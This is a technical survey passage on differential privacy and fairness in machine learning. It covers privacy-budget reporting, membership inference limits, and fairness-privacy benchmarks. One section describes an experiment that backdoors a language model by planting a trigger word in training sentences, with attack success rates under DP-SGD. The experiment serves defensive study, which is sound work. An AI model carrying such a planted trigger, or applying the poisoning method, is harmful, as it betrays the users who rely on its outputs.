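An algorithm that uses Gaussian noise satisfies a whole curve of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pairs, and researchers choose which one to publish. Engineers often track the privacy loss with a different number, $\rho$, which they then convert by a formula such as

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

In an example from Near and Darais, the same level of protection, $\rho=0.1$, gives $\varepsilon=1.45$ at $\delta=10^{-2}$ and $\varepsilon=4.39$ at $\delta=10^{-20}$. They recommend $\delta=10^{-5}$ for most conversions and ask researchers to publish the original parameters so that others can redo the conversion.

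A larger $\varepsilon$ can even mean better protection if $\delta$ is smaller. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) report that Gaussian noise giving $\varepsilon=8$ at $\delta=10^{-9}$ protects more than noise giving $\varepsilon=6$ at $\delta=10^{-5}$. Values of $\delta$ often differ because researchers usually set them according to the size of the dataset. Demelius and colleagues used $\varepsilon=5$ in all their main experiments, but with $\delta=10^{-5}$ for tables and $10^{-6}$ for images, so their image models had slightly stronger protection.

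### How engineers add up the steps

The accounting method also changes the published figure. Suppose the bank trains its model in 100 steps, using all its records in each step and noise ten times the clipping limit ($\sigma=10$). At $\delta=10^{-5}$, three valid calculations give very different budgets:

| Method | Total $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|
| Add up the budgets of the 100 steps | 45 |
| Add up $\rho$ over the steps, then convert | 5.3 |
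| Calculate the combined effect of the noise exactly | 4.4 |

The model and its leakage are the same in every row, so an older study with a large $\varepsilon$ may have protected people better than its figure suggests.

### Who adds the noise

With central differential privacy, the bank adds noise only to its results. The local version described earlier also protects people from the bank itself. Local methods usually use the replacement definition, according to *Lowering the cost of anonymization*. That definition makes the same $\varepsilon$ even stricter.

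This protection greatly reduces accuracy. If the bank counts the defaulters among 10,000 borrowers at $\varepsilon=1$, central Laplace noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 people. If each borrower used randomised response instead, the corrected count would have a standard deviation of about 96. A study that ranked the two methods by accuracy at equal $\varepsilon$ would ignore most of what the local method offers.

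### The cost of tuning

The usual privacy budget covers one training run, but developers often try hundreds of settings before choosing a model. Even the chosen settings can reveal something about the data. In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier on 40 artificial records, then added eight outliers. The outliers changed which value of one setting worked best, so someone who saw the chosen value could infer whether the outliers were in the data. Papernot and Steinke designed the example to produce this effect, and they describe settings as a narrow channel for leaks.

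If a developer runs $m$ private trainings with a budget of $\varepsilon$ each and publishes the best model, adding the budgets gives a total of $m\varepsilon$. Demelius and colleagues tried 384 settings on some datasets at $\varepsilon=5$, which gives a total of 1,920. No general rule can give a lower total for a fixed number of runs, because for some algorithms the privacy loss is that high. An outcome that is very rare in a single run becomes likely in the best of many, and this can magnify a small difference between neighbouring datasets.

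The privacy loss from tuning falls sharply if the number of runs is random. The developer draws that number from a suitable distribution, picks settings at random for each run, and publishes only the best result. For $\delta=0$, earlier work had shown that the total privacy loss is at most $3\varepsilon$ with one distribution, and Papernot and Steinke reduced this bound to $2\varepsilon$ with another. They also extended the method to algorithms such as DP-SGD. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) reports that the privacy loss grows with the logarithm of the number of runs for some distributions and even more slowly for others, but describes private tuning as still in its infancy. The method requires random search, but many developers use earlier results to decide what to try next.

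Fairness studies differ in whether they count the privacy loss from tuning. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues included it, which raised their total from 5 to 27. Demelius and colleagues left it out. They acknowledge the extra leakage but expect that private tuning would have produced similar fairness results. Some studies reuse an ordinary model's settings, but if those settings were chosen by training on the same records without protection, the stated budget doesn't cover the leakage from that choice either.

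The actual leakage from tuning seems to be much smaller than the bounds. Demelius and colleagues cite *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024), which audited the process and found hardly any leakage to realistic attackers, who can't, for example, control how the developer scores the models. The same study constructs a case in which the true privacy loss nearly reaches the theoretical bound, so the bound can't be much lower in general. A fairness study that doesn't count tuning in its $\varepsilon$ therefore probably understates its formal budget by a lot but its practical leakage by very little. That $\varepsilon$ still shouldn't be compared with one that includes tuning.

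### From a privacy budget to an attack

A privacy budget also limits how well any membership inference attack can work. Let TPR and FPR now be the attacker's true and false positive rates. When $\delta=0$, the definition of differential privacy gives

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\text{FPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-\text{TPR}).$$

Balanced accuracy is $A=\frac12(\text{TPR}+1-\text{FPR})$. Adding the two inequalities and halving the result gives $A\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-A)$, so

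$$A\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

The limit on an attacker's accuracy is 73% at $\varepsilon=1$, 95% at $\varepsilon=3$ and over 99.9% at $\varepsilon=8$. Some algorithms reach this limit. For example, randomised response with two possible answers leaves 99.97% of answers unchanged at $\varepsilon=8$, so an attacker who takes every answer as true is right that often.

DP-SGD at the same budget gives much better protection. Gomez and colleagues show that Gaussian differential privacy usually describes it very accurately. Under this guarantee, telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or one centred on $\mu$, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's limits are then

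$$\text{TPR}\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad A\le\Phi(\mu/2),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The table compares these limits with those from $\varepsilon$ alone. The Gaussian columns assume $\delta=10^{-5}$, which makes $\mu$ about 0.27, 0.72 and 1.67.

| $\varepsilon$ | Balanced accuracy: $\varepsilon$ alone | Balanced accuracy: Gaussian | TPR at 0.1% FPR: $\varepsilon$ alone | TPR at 0.1% FPR: Gaussian |
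|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 55.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 79.8% | 99.97% | 7.8% |

A single $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ pair can be misleading, as the 2020 US census shows. For the data used to redraw voting districts, the Census Bureau reported $\varepsilon=19.61$ at $\delta=10^{-10}$, a guarantee that on its own hardly restricts an attacker. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the Bureau's original guarantee to calculate the budget with $\delta=0$ that would limit attackers equally at a given false positive rate. This budget is about 4.25 at a rate of 1%, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. At a 1% false positive rate, the census guarantee therefore limits an attacker's true positive rate to about 70%.

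Gomez and colleagues want researchers to report $\mu$, which can be compared across datasets because it involves no choice of $\delta$. Terada and colleagues prefer to report their equivalent $\varepsilon$ with its false positive rate, partly because $\mu$ can exaggerate the leakage of methods that don't use Gaussian noise. Converting between the two scales also requires choosing how to measure an attack's success. Kulynych and Honkela (2026), in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, match $\varepsilon$ to $\mu$ in three ways, each based on a different measure.

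For DP-SGD, $\mu$ seems the better choice because it is a single number that describes the privacy guarantee almost exactly. But $\mu$ does not make DP-SGD comparable with every other method. PATE, for example, releases the winner of a noisy vote, and Gomez and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether the general version of that step has a similarly exact description. DP-SGD and PATE may therefore give different levels of protection at the same $\varepsilon$.

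### When a model resists every attack

Suppose the bank trains a model with DP-SGD at $\varepsilon=8$, and every attack it tries is about 51% accurate. The limit on attack accuracy calculated from $\varepsilon$ alone is 99.97%. Much of this gap arises because $\varepsilon$ alone summarises the guarantee poorly, and the fuller Gaussian calculation lowers the limit to about 80%. People disagree about how to interpret the remaining gap between 51% and 80%.

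On one view, the attacks show the realistic risk. The formal guarantee assumes an attacker who knows every other record in the data, sees every step of training and may have chosen the worst possible dataset. Someone who can only apply for loans and see the decisions has none of these advantages. Adding enough noise to protect against the attacker assumed by the guarantee would make the model less accurate, perhaps mostly for small groups, with little practical benefit.

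The opposing view is that failed attacks show only that those attacks were weak. LiRA found many training-set members that earlier attacks had missed, although the models were no less private than before. The bank can't withdraw a model that others have copied, so the model also has to resist attacks that nobody has invented yet.

An experiment by Pradhan and colleagues supports parts of both views. They trained networks from scratch on 50,000 shopping records. When the attacker could insert only a specially designed record, the measured leakage was below even the add-or-remove budget. When the attacker could insert a specially designed gradient during training, it was close to the larger replacement budget. The weaker attack's result therefore describes what that attack could achieve with its access, and is not evidence that the training procedure leaked less than its guarantee allowed.

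The bank's choice should depend on who can access the model. If it publishes the model's parameters, or trains jointly with other banks that can submit gradients, it should rely on the formal limit. If outsiders see only yes-or-no decisions, the result of a strong attack with realistic access is useful evidence, although a better attack may appear later. Near and Darais report a consensus that privacy budgets up to 1 give strong protection in most cases. They say the actual protection at larger budgets depends heavily on the situation.

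### Why attack scores differ too

Attack results have no common scale either. For a model whose leakage exactly matches $\mu=1$ (an $\varepsilon$ of about 4.4 at $\delta=10^{-5}$), the best possible attack would get all of these scores:

| Score | Blind guessing | Best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 69% |
| AUC | 50% | 76% |
| Advantage (TPR minus FPR) | 0 | 38 points |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 10% | 39% |
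| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 0.1% | 1.8% |

A paper that reports 1.8% and one that reports 76% could be describing the same model. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate shows the worst cases better, but measuring it takes many test records. With 25 non-members from a small subgroup, a single mistake gives a false positive rate of 4%, so no one can reliably measure the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is a practical reason to use balanced accuracy for small subgroups.

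Attacks with the same name can also work differently. The original LiRA estimates how models behave on each record separately. Suleymanov and colleagues adapted it to audit subgroups, and their formulas estimate one pair of distributions for a whole subgroup. That version can't fully account for records that are easy for every model, and accounting for them was a large part of the original LiRA's advantage.

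Results also depend on how many models are trained for the test. With too few comparison models, LiRA's estimates are noisy. In audits that try to measure $\varepsilon$ directly, the number of models also limits how large a value the auditor can establish. Suppose an auditor trains 100 models, 50 with a record and 50 without, and the attack classifies all 100 correctly. The 95% confidence intervals still include error rates of up to about 7%, so the auditor can establish only that $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.93/0.07)\approx 2.6$. With 2,500 models and no mistakes, the lower bound would be about 5.8. Pradhan and colleagues got more information from each run by estimating $\mu$ first, but when batches were small, their estimates were still rising at 2,500 models.

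Papers also assume attackers with different powers. Pradhan and colleagues distinguish attackers who see the model at every training step, those who see only the final model but can interfere during training, and those who can only insert records at the start and see how the final model responds to them. Even an attacker who only queries a finished model may see full probabilities or just the final decision, and may or may not know the training settings.

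Finally, as described earlier, an overall attack score can fall while a small subgroup becomes more exposed.

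## Tests that measure both together

Few researchers have published fairness and privacy figures for the same models under the same conditions. Most benchmarks standardise the measurement of either fairness or privacy and leave out the other.

### One-sided benchmarks

Earlier papers reported accuracies on the Adult census data that differed by as much as 17 percentage points, partly because researchers prepared and split the data differently. To address this, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) built the Fair Fairness Benchmark (*FFB*). They prepared 14 datasets in the same way and ran 45,079 experiments on in-processing methods, measuring utility in six ways and fairness in nine.

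They also checked whether each dataset had a gap worth correcting. On ACS Employment, ordinary training gave a statistical parity difference between the sexes of only 0.6 points. On German Credit, the equalized odds gap between the sexes averaged 14.5 points, but its standard deviation across ten runs was 11.6. Neither dataset is well suited to testing how privacy affects these gaps. The gap on ACS Employment has almost no room to shrink, and the variation between runs on German Credit would hide all but the largest changes.

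In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) argue that ranking fairness methods once per dataset is of limited use, because four choices can change the ranking: the stage at which a method intervenes, how people are grouped, the fairness measure, and whether the model gives yes-or-no decisions or scores. Users of their benchmark can vary all four, and they tested ten methods this way.

The choice of groups had a large effect. On a census task about public health insurance, an uncorrected model had a statistical parity violation of 0.046 when the team divided people into two groups. The violation was 0.17 when they took several attributes one at a time, and 0.48 when they combined the attributes. (They measure how far any group's rate is from the overall rate, as a share of the overall rate. In the bank example, approval rates of 50% and 32% around an average of 41% give a violation of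 0.22, where other studies would report a gap of 18 points.)

Results also depended on whether a method's output was judged as decisions or as scores. Error Parity, which sets a separate threshold for each group, kept decision accuracy at about 79%. But when the team judged its output as scores, its AUC was about 70%, compared with 81% for the uncorrected model.

Defrance and her co-authors also had a dataset of 856 pupils with two sets of outcomes: the pupils' actual school results and other people's guesses about them. They trained models on the guesses. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results. The dataset is small, but the same problem could affect any study in which the recorded outcomes are biased. In such studies, part of the apparent loss of accuracy from a fairness intervention may be that the model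 reproduces the bias less closely.

Neither team measured privacy.

### Predicting side effects

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, surveyed studies in which a defence against one risk raised or lowered another. Four of the interactions they found concern fairness and privacy:

| Defence | Side effect | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
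| Differential privacy | Larger gaps between groups | Worse at smaller $\varepsilon$ |
| Group fairness | Easier membership inference | Evidence only for equalized odds |
| Group fairness | Harder to infer a person's sex or race | An attacker who knows the fairness method may still succeed |
| Resampling the data | Harder to infer the make-up of the training data | Gaps between groups grew |

Duddu and his co-authors think that most such effects come from overfitting and memorisation. They list factors that influence both, such as the size of the dataset and the distance of training records from the decision boundary, and record how each defence and risk is related to each factor. This gives a rule for predicting untested interactions. A defence should increase a risk if both are related to a shared factor in the same direction, and reduce it if the directions are opposite.

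Group fairness and membership inference share two factors, and the rule predicts opposite effects on leakage from them. Leakage should rise because fairness training tends to move training records closer to the decision boundary, where they are easier to identify, but it should fall because the training also favours stable patterns over accidental ones. Duddu and colleagues tell users to settle such conflicts by expert judgement, and they generally treat distance from the boundary as one of the dominant factors. That choice predicts more leakage, which is correct for Chang and Shokri's decision trees but wrong for Tian and colleagues' face classifiers. Because the rule needs this much judgement, it is better for suggesting experiments than for replacing them.

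The rule also wrongly predicts how private training affects fairness. The shared factor in this case is the number of rare classes in the data, which implies that differential privacy should reduce discrimination, but the studies in the survey found that differential privacy increases it. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and explain that their factor describes rare outcomes, not rare groups of people.

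One study tested a new prediction, that fairness training makes it harder to reconstruct a person's data from a model's output. It used census records with ten attributes to train one network normally and another with an adversary trained to predict each person's sex and race. In the normal network, the sex with the lower rate of positive predictions received them at 30% of the other sex's rate, compared with 91% in the network trained for fairness. The attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with fairness training, as predicted.

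However, accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%, not far above the roughly 75% that a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. The fair model's output may have contained less information of any kind. The benefit also disappeared when the number of attributes rose to 20, where the reconstruction error was 0.93 for both models.

### A library for testing side effects

Two of the survey's authors then helped build a tool for measuring interactions directly. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, reviewed 11 existing libraries, including AIF360, Fairlearn, Opacus and Privacy Meter, and found that none could test how a defence against one risk affects an unrelated one. Their own Python library covers eight risks. Three concern security: fooling a model with altered inputs, poisoning its training data and stealing the model. The others concern privacy and fairness:

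| Risk | Attack included | Defence included | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | LiRA | DP-SGD | AUC, balanced accuracy, true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
| Inferring a hidden attribute | Yes | None | AUC, balanced accuracy |
| Reconstructing training data | Yes | DP-SGD | Error and similarity |
| Inferring the make-up of the training data | Yes | None | Attack accuracy |
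| Discrimination | Not needed | Adversarial debiasing | Statistical parity, true and false positive rates, equalized odds, ratio of approval rates |

All the modules accept models in the same format. A researcher could train a model on census records with DP-SGD and then calculate its fairness gaps, or train one with adversarial debiasing (the method in the reconstruction test above) and then attack it with LiRA.

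Waheed and colleagues report neither experiment. Their examples mostly concern security, such as whether training on altered inputs makes a model easier to steal. AMULET also can't yet combine two defences that act during training, so it can't train a model with both DP-SGD and adversarial debiasing, the library's only fairness intervention.

One of their experiments is still useful for thinking about joint tests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify sentences as positive or negative. Before fine-tuning, they inserted a trigger word into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a label chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave that label to new sentences containing the trigger.

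| Poisoned sentences | No defence | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=8$ | DP-SGD, $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD looks like an excellent defence against poisoning when 67 sentences are poisoned, but useless when 3,367 are. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, and the limit weakens as more records push the model the same way. A private model probably fails to learn a trigger planted in 67 sentences for much the same reason that it can fail to learn a real pattern shared by 67 borrowers. Testing private training on a single dataset, with one minority of one size, could therefore be as misleading as reading a single row of this table.

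The library's membership attack, LiRA, also gave very different results in two versions. The "offline" version needs less computation because it uses only comparison models that did not train on the record being tested. Against a network that Waheed and colleagues had deliberately overfitted to photographs of faces, the full attack had a balanced accuracy of 60.7% and the offline version 50.4%, barely better than guessing. Researchers who used only the offline version might have concluded that the network was private.

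### Four versions of the same model

To see how privacy and a fairness intervention affect each other, researchers need four versions of a model: one with neither, one with privacy only, one with the intervention only and one with both. Suppose the bank trained all four and measured these statistical parity differences:

| | No fairness intervention | Fairness intervention |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 18 points | 4 points |
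| Privacy | 22 points | 9 points |

If the bank compared only the first model with the last, it would find that the gap had halved. Comparing all four shows that privacy widened the gap by 4 points without the intervention and by 5 points with it. The intervention narrowed the gap by 14 points in the ordinary model and by 13 in the private one, so it worked almost as well under privacy.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi used this design in their July 2026 benchmark. They trained the private models on DP synthetic data, mostly from AIM, which builds artificial records from noisy tables of counts. They tested 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, three types of classifier (logistic regression, plus random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees) and 20 random seeds. They tested all models on real records held back from training.

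Three of the four datasets (Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome for Utah) contained real records, and the fourth, BiasOnDemand, contained 30,000 artificial ones. Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted BiasOnDemand's settings until models trained on it had large fairness gaps. Large gaps leave more for an intervention to correct, so the average improvement across the four datasets may be larger than a typical lender should expect.

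They tested eight fairness interventions. The last column describes how each performed on AIM's data.

| Stage | Intervention | How it works | Result with private data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Weights each combination of group and outcome | Reliable reductions in the parity gap, some loss of accuracy |
| | Disparate impact remover | Alters inputs to weaken their link with the group | Almost no effect |
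| | Learning fair representations | Recodes records to hide the group | Gaps often near zero, but the largest losses of accuracy |
| In-processing | Exponentiated gradient | Enforces a fairness constraint through repeated training | Moderate reductions, little loss of accuracy |
| | Grid search | Tries a range of penalties for unfairness and keeps the best | Almost no effect |
| Post-processing | Reject option classification | Changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group | Large reductions, moderate loss of accuracy |
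| | Equalized odds | Changes decisions with set probabilities, as Hardt and colleagues proposed | Large reductions, often with little loss of accuracy |
| | Calibrated equalized odds | Equalises error rates while keeping scores usable as probabilities | Varied with the dataset and measure |

Learning fair representations was also unstable. On COMPAS, the recoded data sometimes contained only one outcome, and no classifier could learn from them.

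### What the interventions changed

The average changes reported earlier come from pairs of private models that differ only in whether they had a fairness intervention. A negative change means a fairer result. The table also shows how often each gap narrowed.

| Measure | Average change | Pairs in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
| Statistical parity difference | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
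| Accuracy gap | +2.0 points | 40.0% |

An intervention that narrows one gap between groups can widen the accuracy gap, as the bank example shows. If the bank closed its 18-point approval gap by approving 18 more people in group B, at least 14 of them would default. Correct decisions in group B would fall from 80 to at most 70, so the accuracy gap would grow from zero to at least 10 points.

The averages combine useful interventions with ones that did almost nothing, so a well-chosen method should do better than the table's averages. On the other hand, the test used 20,998 of the 23,040 pairs in the full design. Some of the missing pairs are probably from runs in which training failed, and leaving those runs out would make unreliable methods look better.

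The reported confidence intervals are very narrow. The one for equal opportunity, for example, runs from −12.1 to −11.6 points. But these intervals assume that the 20,998 pairs are independent, when the pairs come from only four datasets and each private model appears in up to eight pairs. The results leave little doubt that interventions narrowed the first two gaps on average in these datasets, but they can't show how much the average would change with a fifth dataset.

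The significance test also uses only two of the four versions, privacy alone and privacy with an intervention, so it cannot show whether interventions work less well on private data than on real data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi rely on plots for that comparison. With AIM, several interventions moved private models closer to the results of the same interventions on real data, but often did not match them.

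### A combined score

To compare the three stages, Angelozzi and Arcolezi combined utility and fairness into one number. If $U$ is a model's accuracy or similar score, $m$ is its fairness gap and $w$ is the weight on utility, then

$$S=\sqrt{w(1-U)^2+(1-w)m^2}.$$

This is a weighted distance from a perfect model, which would have $U=1$ and $m=0$, so lower is better. They set $w=0.5$.

The weight can decide which model ranks first. Suppose the bank has one model with an accuracy of 0.85 and a gap of 0.20, and another with an accuracy of 0.78 and a gap of 0.05.

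| Weight on utility | First model | Second model | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=0.5$ | $\sqrt{0.5(0.15)^2+0.5(0.20)^2}=0.177$ | $\sqrt{0.5(0.22)^2+0.5(0.05)^2}=0.160$ | Second |
| $w=0.8$ | $\sqrt{0.8(0.15)^2+0.2(0.20)^2}=0.161$ | $\sqrt{0.8(0.22)^2+0.2(0.05)^2}=0.198$ | First |

The ranking switches at a weight of about 0.59. The bank can't determine from the data whether its weight should be above or below that value, because the choice depends on how much accuracy the bank should give up for a smaller gap.

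The score can also make a useless model look good. On Adult, a model that predicts a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate and scores 0.177 at equal weights, the same as the first model. Angelozzi and Arcolezi partly guard against this by repeating the comparison with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. Because the useless model never predicts a high income, its F1 score is zero and its combined score rises to 0.707.

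When $m$ is the statistical parity difference and the groups repay at different rates, no model can reach $S=0$, because a perfect predictor would violate statistical parity.

Post-processing was the best stage by this score. It beat pre-processing in 72.8% of comparisons, by an average of 0.020, and in-processing in 79.2%, by an average of 0.029. These differences are modest but meaningful, given that the two models in the example differ by 0.017 at equal weights. The comparison covers equal opportunity and statistical parity but not the accuracy gap.

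Angelozzi and Arcolezi picked each stage's winner using the test data, which is a weakness. For every combination of dataset, classifier, budget, seed and measures, they took the lowest test score within the stage. A bank can't do this, because it has to choose a method before it knows how the model will perform on new applicants. Picking the best of several test results makes every stage look better than it would in practice, especially stages with many methods or erratic ones.

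However, post-processing didn't benefit from having more methods to choose from. It had two, while pre-processing had three, because the comparison left out calibrated equalized odds. Including that method could only have lowered post-processing's best score or left it unchanged. The ranking may therefore be right even if the sizes of the leads are wrong.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi also checked whether in-processing had performed worse because of its default settings. They tried 25 combinations of settings for each of the two methods, and the results changed only slightly.

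### Calibration data outside the guarantee

Post-processing methods learn their corrections from data. Angelozzi and Arcolezi split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They replaced the training records with DP synthetic data but calibrated the post-processing methods on real records. On Adult, the real records of about 9,500 people therefore helped determine the final decisions, and the stated privacy budget did not cover this use.

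The guarantee for the people in the training data still holds, because the calibration step doesn't use their records. But it doesn't cover the people in the calibration set, so a bank would be wrong to report $\varepsilon=0.05$ for the finished system. A few probabilities estimated from thousands of people probably reveal little about any one of them, though the risk is greater if one group has only a handful of members. Calibrating on real data may also have given post-processing an unfair advantage, since the other methods learned their corrections from artificial records.

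Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested this by giving the synthesizer both the training and calibration records. They then split its artificial output into training and calibration parts, so the stated budget covered everyone whose data shaped the model. Reject option classification and equalized odds still gave the best results. Artificial calibration data made more difference at budgets below 1, where the noise is greatest.

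This makes it unlikely that post-processing did better only because it had access to real data. The check is less thorough than the main experiment because it covers only the three real datasets with XGBoost, plus Adult with the other two classifiers, and presents the results as plots without new significance tests. The synthesizer also trained on data from a third more real people than before, which could have offset some of the harm from using synthetic calibration data.

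A post-processing method that favours a disadvantaged group or applies different probabilities to different groups must know the group of every new applicant, which is a further loss of privacy that no privacy budget covers. Defrance and colleagues point out that meeting this requirement is often infeasible. For example, a bank that is allowed to use ethnicity only to test its model could not use the benchmark's best methods to correct gaps between ethnic groups.

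### How far the results apply

All four datasets are tables with a yes-or-no outcome and two groups. The benchmark can't show whether an intervention that helps women on average harms older women or women from a small ethnic minority.

The two synthesizers, AIM and its predecessor MST, use the same software to fit a distribution to their noisy tables. With MST, the interventions still narrowed the gaps, but utility stayed well below that of the same interventions on real data, even at large privacy budgets. This would happen if much of the loss came from patterns that MST's tables leave out, because reducing the noise can't restore them. A generator based on neural networks could fail in other ways.

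The choice of utility measure also affected how harmful the interventions looked. On the Adult dataset, logistic regression was fairly accurate but missed many people with high incomes. Several interventions lowered its accuracy but found more of those people, so its F1 score barely fell.

Angelozzi and Arcolezi report only $\varepsilon$ as a measure of privacy. They ran no attacks, so they can't say whether the fairness interventions changed what the models leaked about the calibration records, or how much protection a privacy budget of 20 gave in practice. Suleymanov and colleagues' subgroup audit, from the same month, did measure attacks, but on models trained directly on real records, and nobody has yet combined the two designs.

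### Separate scores for language models

Broad tests of language models often cover both fairness and privacy, but in separate modules with separate questions. TrustLLM, one of the best-known suites, scores models on several dimensions, including these two. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) uses TrustLLM's dimensions to test small language models and larger ones compressed by pruning, which deletes some of a model's parameters. The table shows some of the paper's results for Google's Gemma-1.1-7B. SparseGPT and Wanda are methods for choosing which parameters to delete, and here both remove half of them. The overall score is the average of privacy, fairness, ethics and robustness.

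| Version | Privacy | Fairness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 44.7% | 64.0% |
| Pruned with Wanda | 52.7% | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| Pruned with SparseGPT | 59.2% | 32.7% | 58.6% |

Pruning with Wanda raised the fairness score by almost 10 points and lowered the privacy score by more than 7, while the overall score fell by less than 3. SparseGPT had almost no effect on privacy and cut fairness by 12 points. The overall score alone doesn't show these changes. The separate scores can't show whether the people affected by unfairness were also the people whose data the model exposed, because the two modules don't test the same people.

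These suites often use "privacy" differently from the rest of the field, to mean that a model protects private information when someone asks for it. In *TrustLDM* (2026), which tests language models that generate text by diffusion, the model plays a database manager and does well if it withholds the private information requested. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) similarly defines privacy as the ability to detect risks of disclosure and protect personal data from unauthorised requests.

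This kind of discretion and differential privacy are independent, so a good score on one is no evidence of the other. A model may refuse every request for a phone number and still give unusually confident predictions on its training text, which would let an attacker identify that text. A model trained with a small $\varepsilon$ may still repeat a phone number that a user has typed into the conversation, because differential privacy covers only the training data. A bank's chatbot needs both kinds of protection.

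Some suites do test for leaks from training data. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, measures both these leaks and leaks of personal details, but it too uses a different group of datasets for each of its four subjects. It follows the approach of DecodingTrust, a 2023 suite by Wang and colleagues.

Fairness tests vary just as much. The fairness module of *TrustLDM* gives models the records of 100 women and 100 men from the Adult dataset and asks them to predict whether each person has a high income. For a model that is 80% accurate, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy gap between the sexes is about 11 points, so a smaller gap could be due to chance. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) measures differences in statistical parity and equalized odds, as studies of lending models do, but does not include privacy among its four dimensions.

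Refusals make all these scores harder to interpret. A refusal is the right answer to a request for someone's private data, but most of the measures in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* count refusals as errors, so the paper reports the refusal rate separately. Without that rate, a model that had started refusing more requests of every kind could appear to protect privacy better than before.

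### Private fine-tuning and bias

*Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) compares several methods of fine-tuning language models with differential privacy on utility and resistance to privacy attacks. Full fine-tuning, which updates the whole model, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, both gave good trade-offs. Prefix tuning, which trains only a set of extra inputs to the model, lost much more utility. The paper compares privacy with utility but does not measure differences between groups.

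*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) brings in fairness through three tests of stereotypes: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias. StereoSet gives a stereotype score (SS), the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an anti-stereotyped one, so 50 means no preference. A second score, LMS, is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. StereoSet's authors combine them as

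$$\text{ICAT}=\text{LMS}\times\frac{\min(\text{SS},\,100-\text{SS})}{50}.$$

Combining the two scores matters for private models because a model that has learned nothing can still appear unbiased. A model that chose sentences at random would have a perfect stereotype score of 50, but its LMS would also be 50, so its ICAT would be only 50 out of 100. A smaller loss of language ability may not lower ICAT. If private fine-tuning reduced LMS from 90 to 75 and the stereotype score from 62 to 54, ICAT would rise slightly, from 68.4 to 69.0, even though the model had become much worse at recognising sensible language.

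These tests also measure a different kind of unfairness from the gaps between groups in a lending model. A language model might show few stereotypes in test sentences and still misjudge loan applications from one group more often than from another.

*The Tug of War Within* (2024) reports that fine-tuning language models on thousands of examples to improve their awareness of privacy significantly reduced their awareness of fairness. It proposes SPIN, a method that requires no further training. SPIN suppresses neurons linked to both subjects, so that a change in one kind of awareness has less effect on the other. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, SPIN improved awareness of fairness by 12.2% and of privacy by 14.0%, without reducing general ability.

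The conflict resembles the one between DP-SGD and group fairness, but the harm to fairness comes from neurons that serve both fairness and privacy, not from clipping and noise. SPIN may therefore make a chatbot more careful about both, but that is no reason to expect it to narrow the accuracy gap of a privately trained model or stop a membership inference attack.

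## What a shared benchmark and reporting standard would need

A benchmark fixes the data, task and procedure so that researchers can rank methods, while a reporting standard specifies what people disclose about a model so that readers can compare results from different tasks. Someone who has invented a new form of private training needs a benchmark, but a bank that can't share the borrowers' files it trained its model on needs a reporting standard.

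### Data for the benchmark

Waheed and colleagues argue that researchers need standard datasets, test procedures and assumptions about the attacker to study systematically how a defence against one risk affects another. The organisers should publish the prepared records, because versions of a dataset with the same name, such as "COMPAS", can have different contents. Each dataset needs separate training records, calibration records for post-processing, test records, and records on which an attacker can train comparison models. The privacy budget should cover the calibration records too, since they also affect the final decisions.

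A benchmark needs more than one split, because the measured fairness gap depends on who happens to be in the test data. Twenty numbered splits, the same for every method, would let researchers average out some of that chance variation and still compare methods on the same people.

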